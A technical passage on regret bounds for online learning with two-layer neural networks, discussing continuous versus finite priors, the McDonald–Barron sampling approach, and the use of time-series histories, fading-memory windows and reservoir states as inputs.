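For a continuous prior, the regret bound replaces ln S with the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the good networks. If the target is ψ(x_1), w must put nearly all its weight on the first input. The vectors with w_1 ≥ 0.9 fill a fraction 10^(−d)/2 of the ℓ1 ball. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 10^(−1000), while the finite list gives the exact neuron a probability of at least 10^(−132). If all m neurons must lie in this region, the bound on regret per round includes a term of about 2.3md/(βn). But the sampling theorem requires md to be at least 800(βn)², so this term exceeds 1,800βn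 and the bound is useless.

A finite list does not resolve the conflict. The sampling proof extends to lists with q larger than the order of n, but the regret bound is then too large to be useful, since it needs qm to be well below βn. McDonald tries to transfer the risk bound from the list to the continuous prior by drawing both kinds of weights together. An inequality that he conjectures but cannot prove would give a squared error of order n^(−1/6), up to logarithms. With the parameters that give this rate, the sampling condition would still require d to be of order n^(3/2).

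*Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, a 2024 paper by McDonald and Barron on the greedy version, uses a Gaussian prior instead. If the prior's variance is small enough, the density of ξ is log-concave for every d. A small variance again favors weights near zero.

Even where the theorem applies, the computation is heavy. Each step of the walk for ξ needs the average weights given the current ξ, which a second walk has to estimate. The online learner also needs a new posterior over md variables in every round. The greedy version needs m times as many posteriors, but each has only d variables. McDonald and Barron treat the sampler as a black box and leave its step sizes and running time to later work.

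### Histories as inputs

The regret bound holds even if x_t depends on earlier outcomes or anything else that happened before round t. To predict a time series, the learner can let x_t be the last d values of the series, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The comparison function is then the best network of total weight V that reads the same window. The bound does not require independence, and it holds even if the series has trends, cycles or sudden changes. Lengthening the window from a thousand values to a million raises the bound in the example from 0.074 to 0.092.

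Some systems depend on their entire past, but with a fading memory. Suppose each neuron in h has inner weights over the whole history of a series u. The absolute values of these weights sum to at most 1, and those for values more than L steps old sum to at most 0.99^L. Cutting off the history after L steps then changes each neuron by at most 0.99^L and half the squared error by at most CV · 0.99^L. With C = 2 and V = 1, a window of 760 steps keeps the change in half the squared error below 0.001. If the memory lasts ten times as long, with 0.999 instead of 0.99, the window must be ten times longer, but the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the window length.

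A learner can also summarize the past in a fixed number of variables. For example,

s_t = 0.99 s_(t−1) + 0.01 u_t

is a running average that remembers roughly the last hundred values, and a bank of such averages with different rates can serve as x_t. More generally, x_t can be the state of any fixed recurrent system whose variables stay between −1 and 1. Reservoir computing works in this way: it leaves the recurrent part untrained and fits only a function of its state. The regret bound then compares the learner with the best two-layer network that reads this state, so the comparison leaves out whatever the state has forgotten.

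When the data are random but dependent, the regret bound also limits how far the predictions are from the true system. Suppose that y_t = g(x_t) + noise, where the noise has mean zero given the past and the present input, and the outcomes stay bounded. The noise then cancels on average when the predictions are compared with g, so the expected regret equals half the average squared distance between p_t and g(x_t). If g has total weight at most 1, this average squared distance is at most 0.15 in the example with a million rounds. This result needs no condition on how quickly the dependence fades, unlike the bounds of Halgryn and colleagues for replayed data.

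This guarantee covers only the predictions made along the observed history. It does not ensure that the average of the predictors will do well on a separate run of the system, because the argument for averaging relied on independent samples. It also does not cover training the recurrent weights, since changing one of them changes every later state, so the comparison network would no longer receive the same inputs as the learner.
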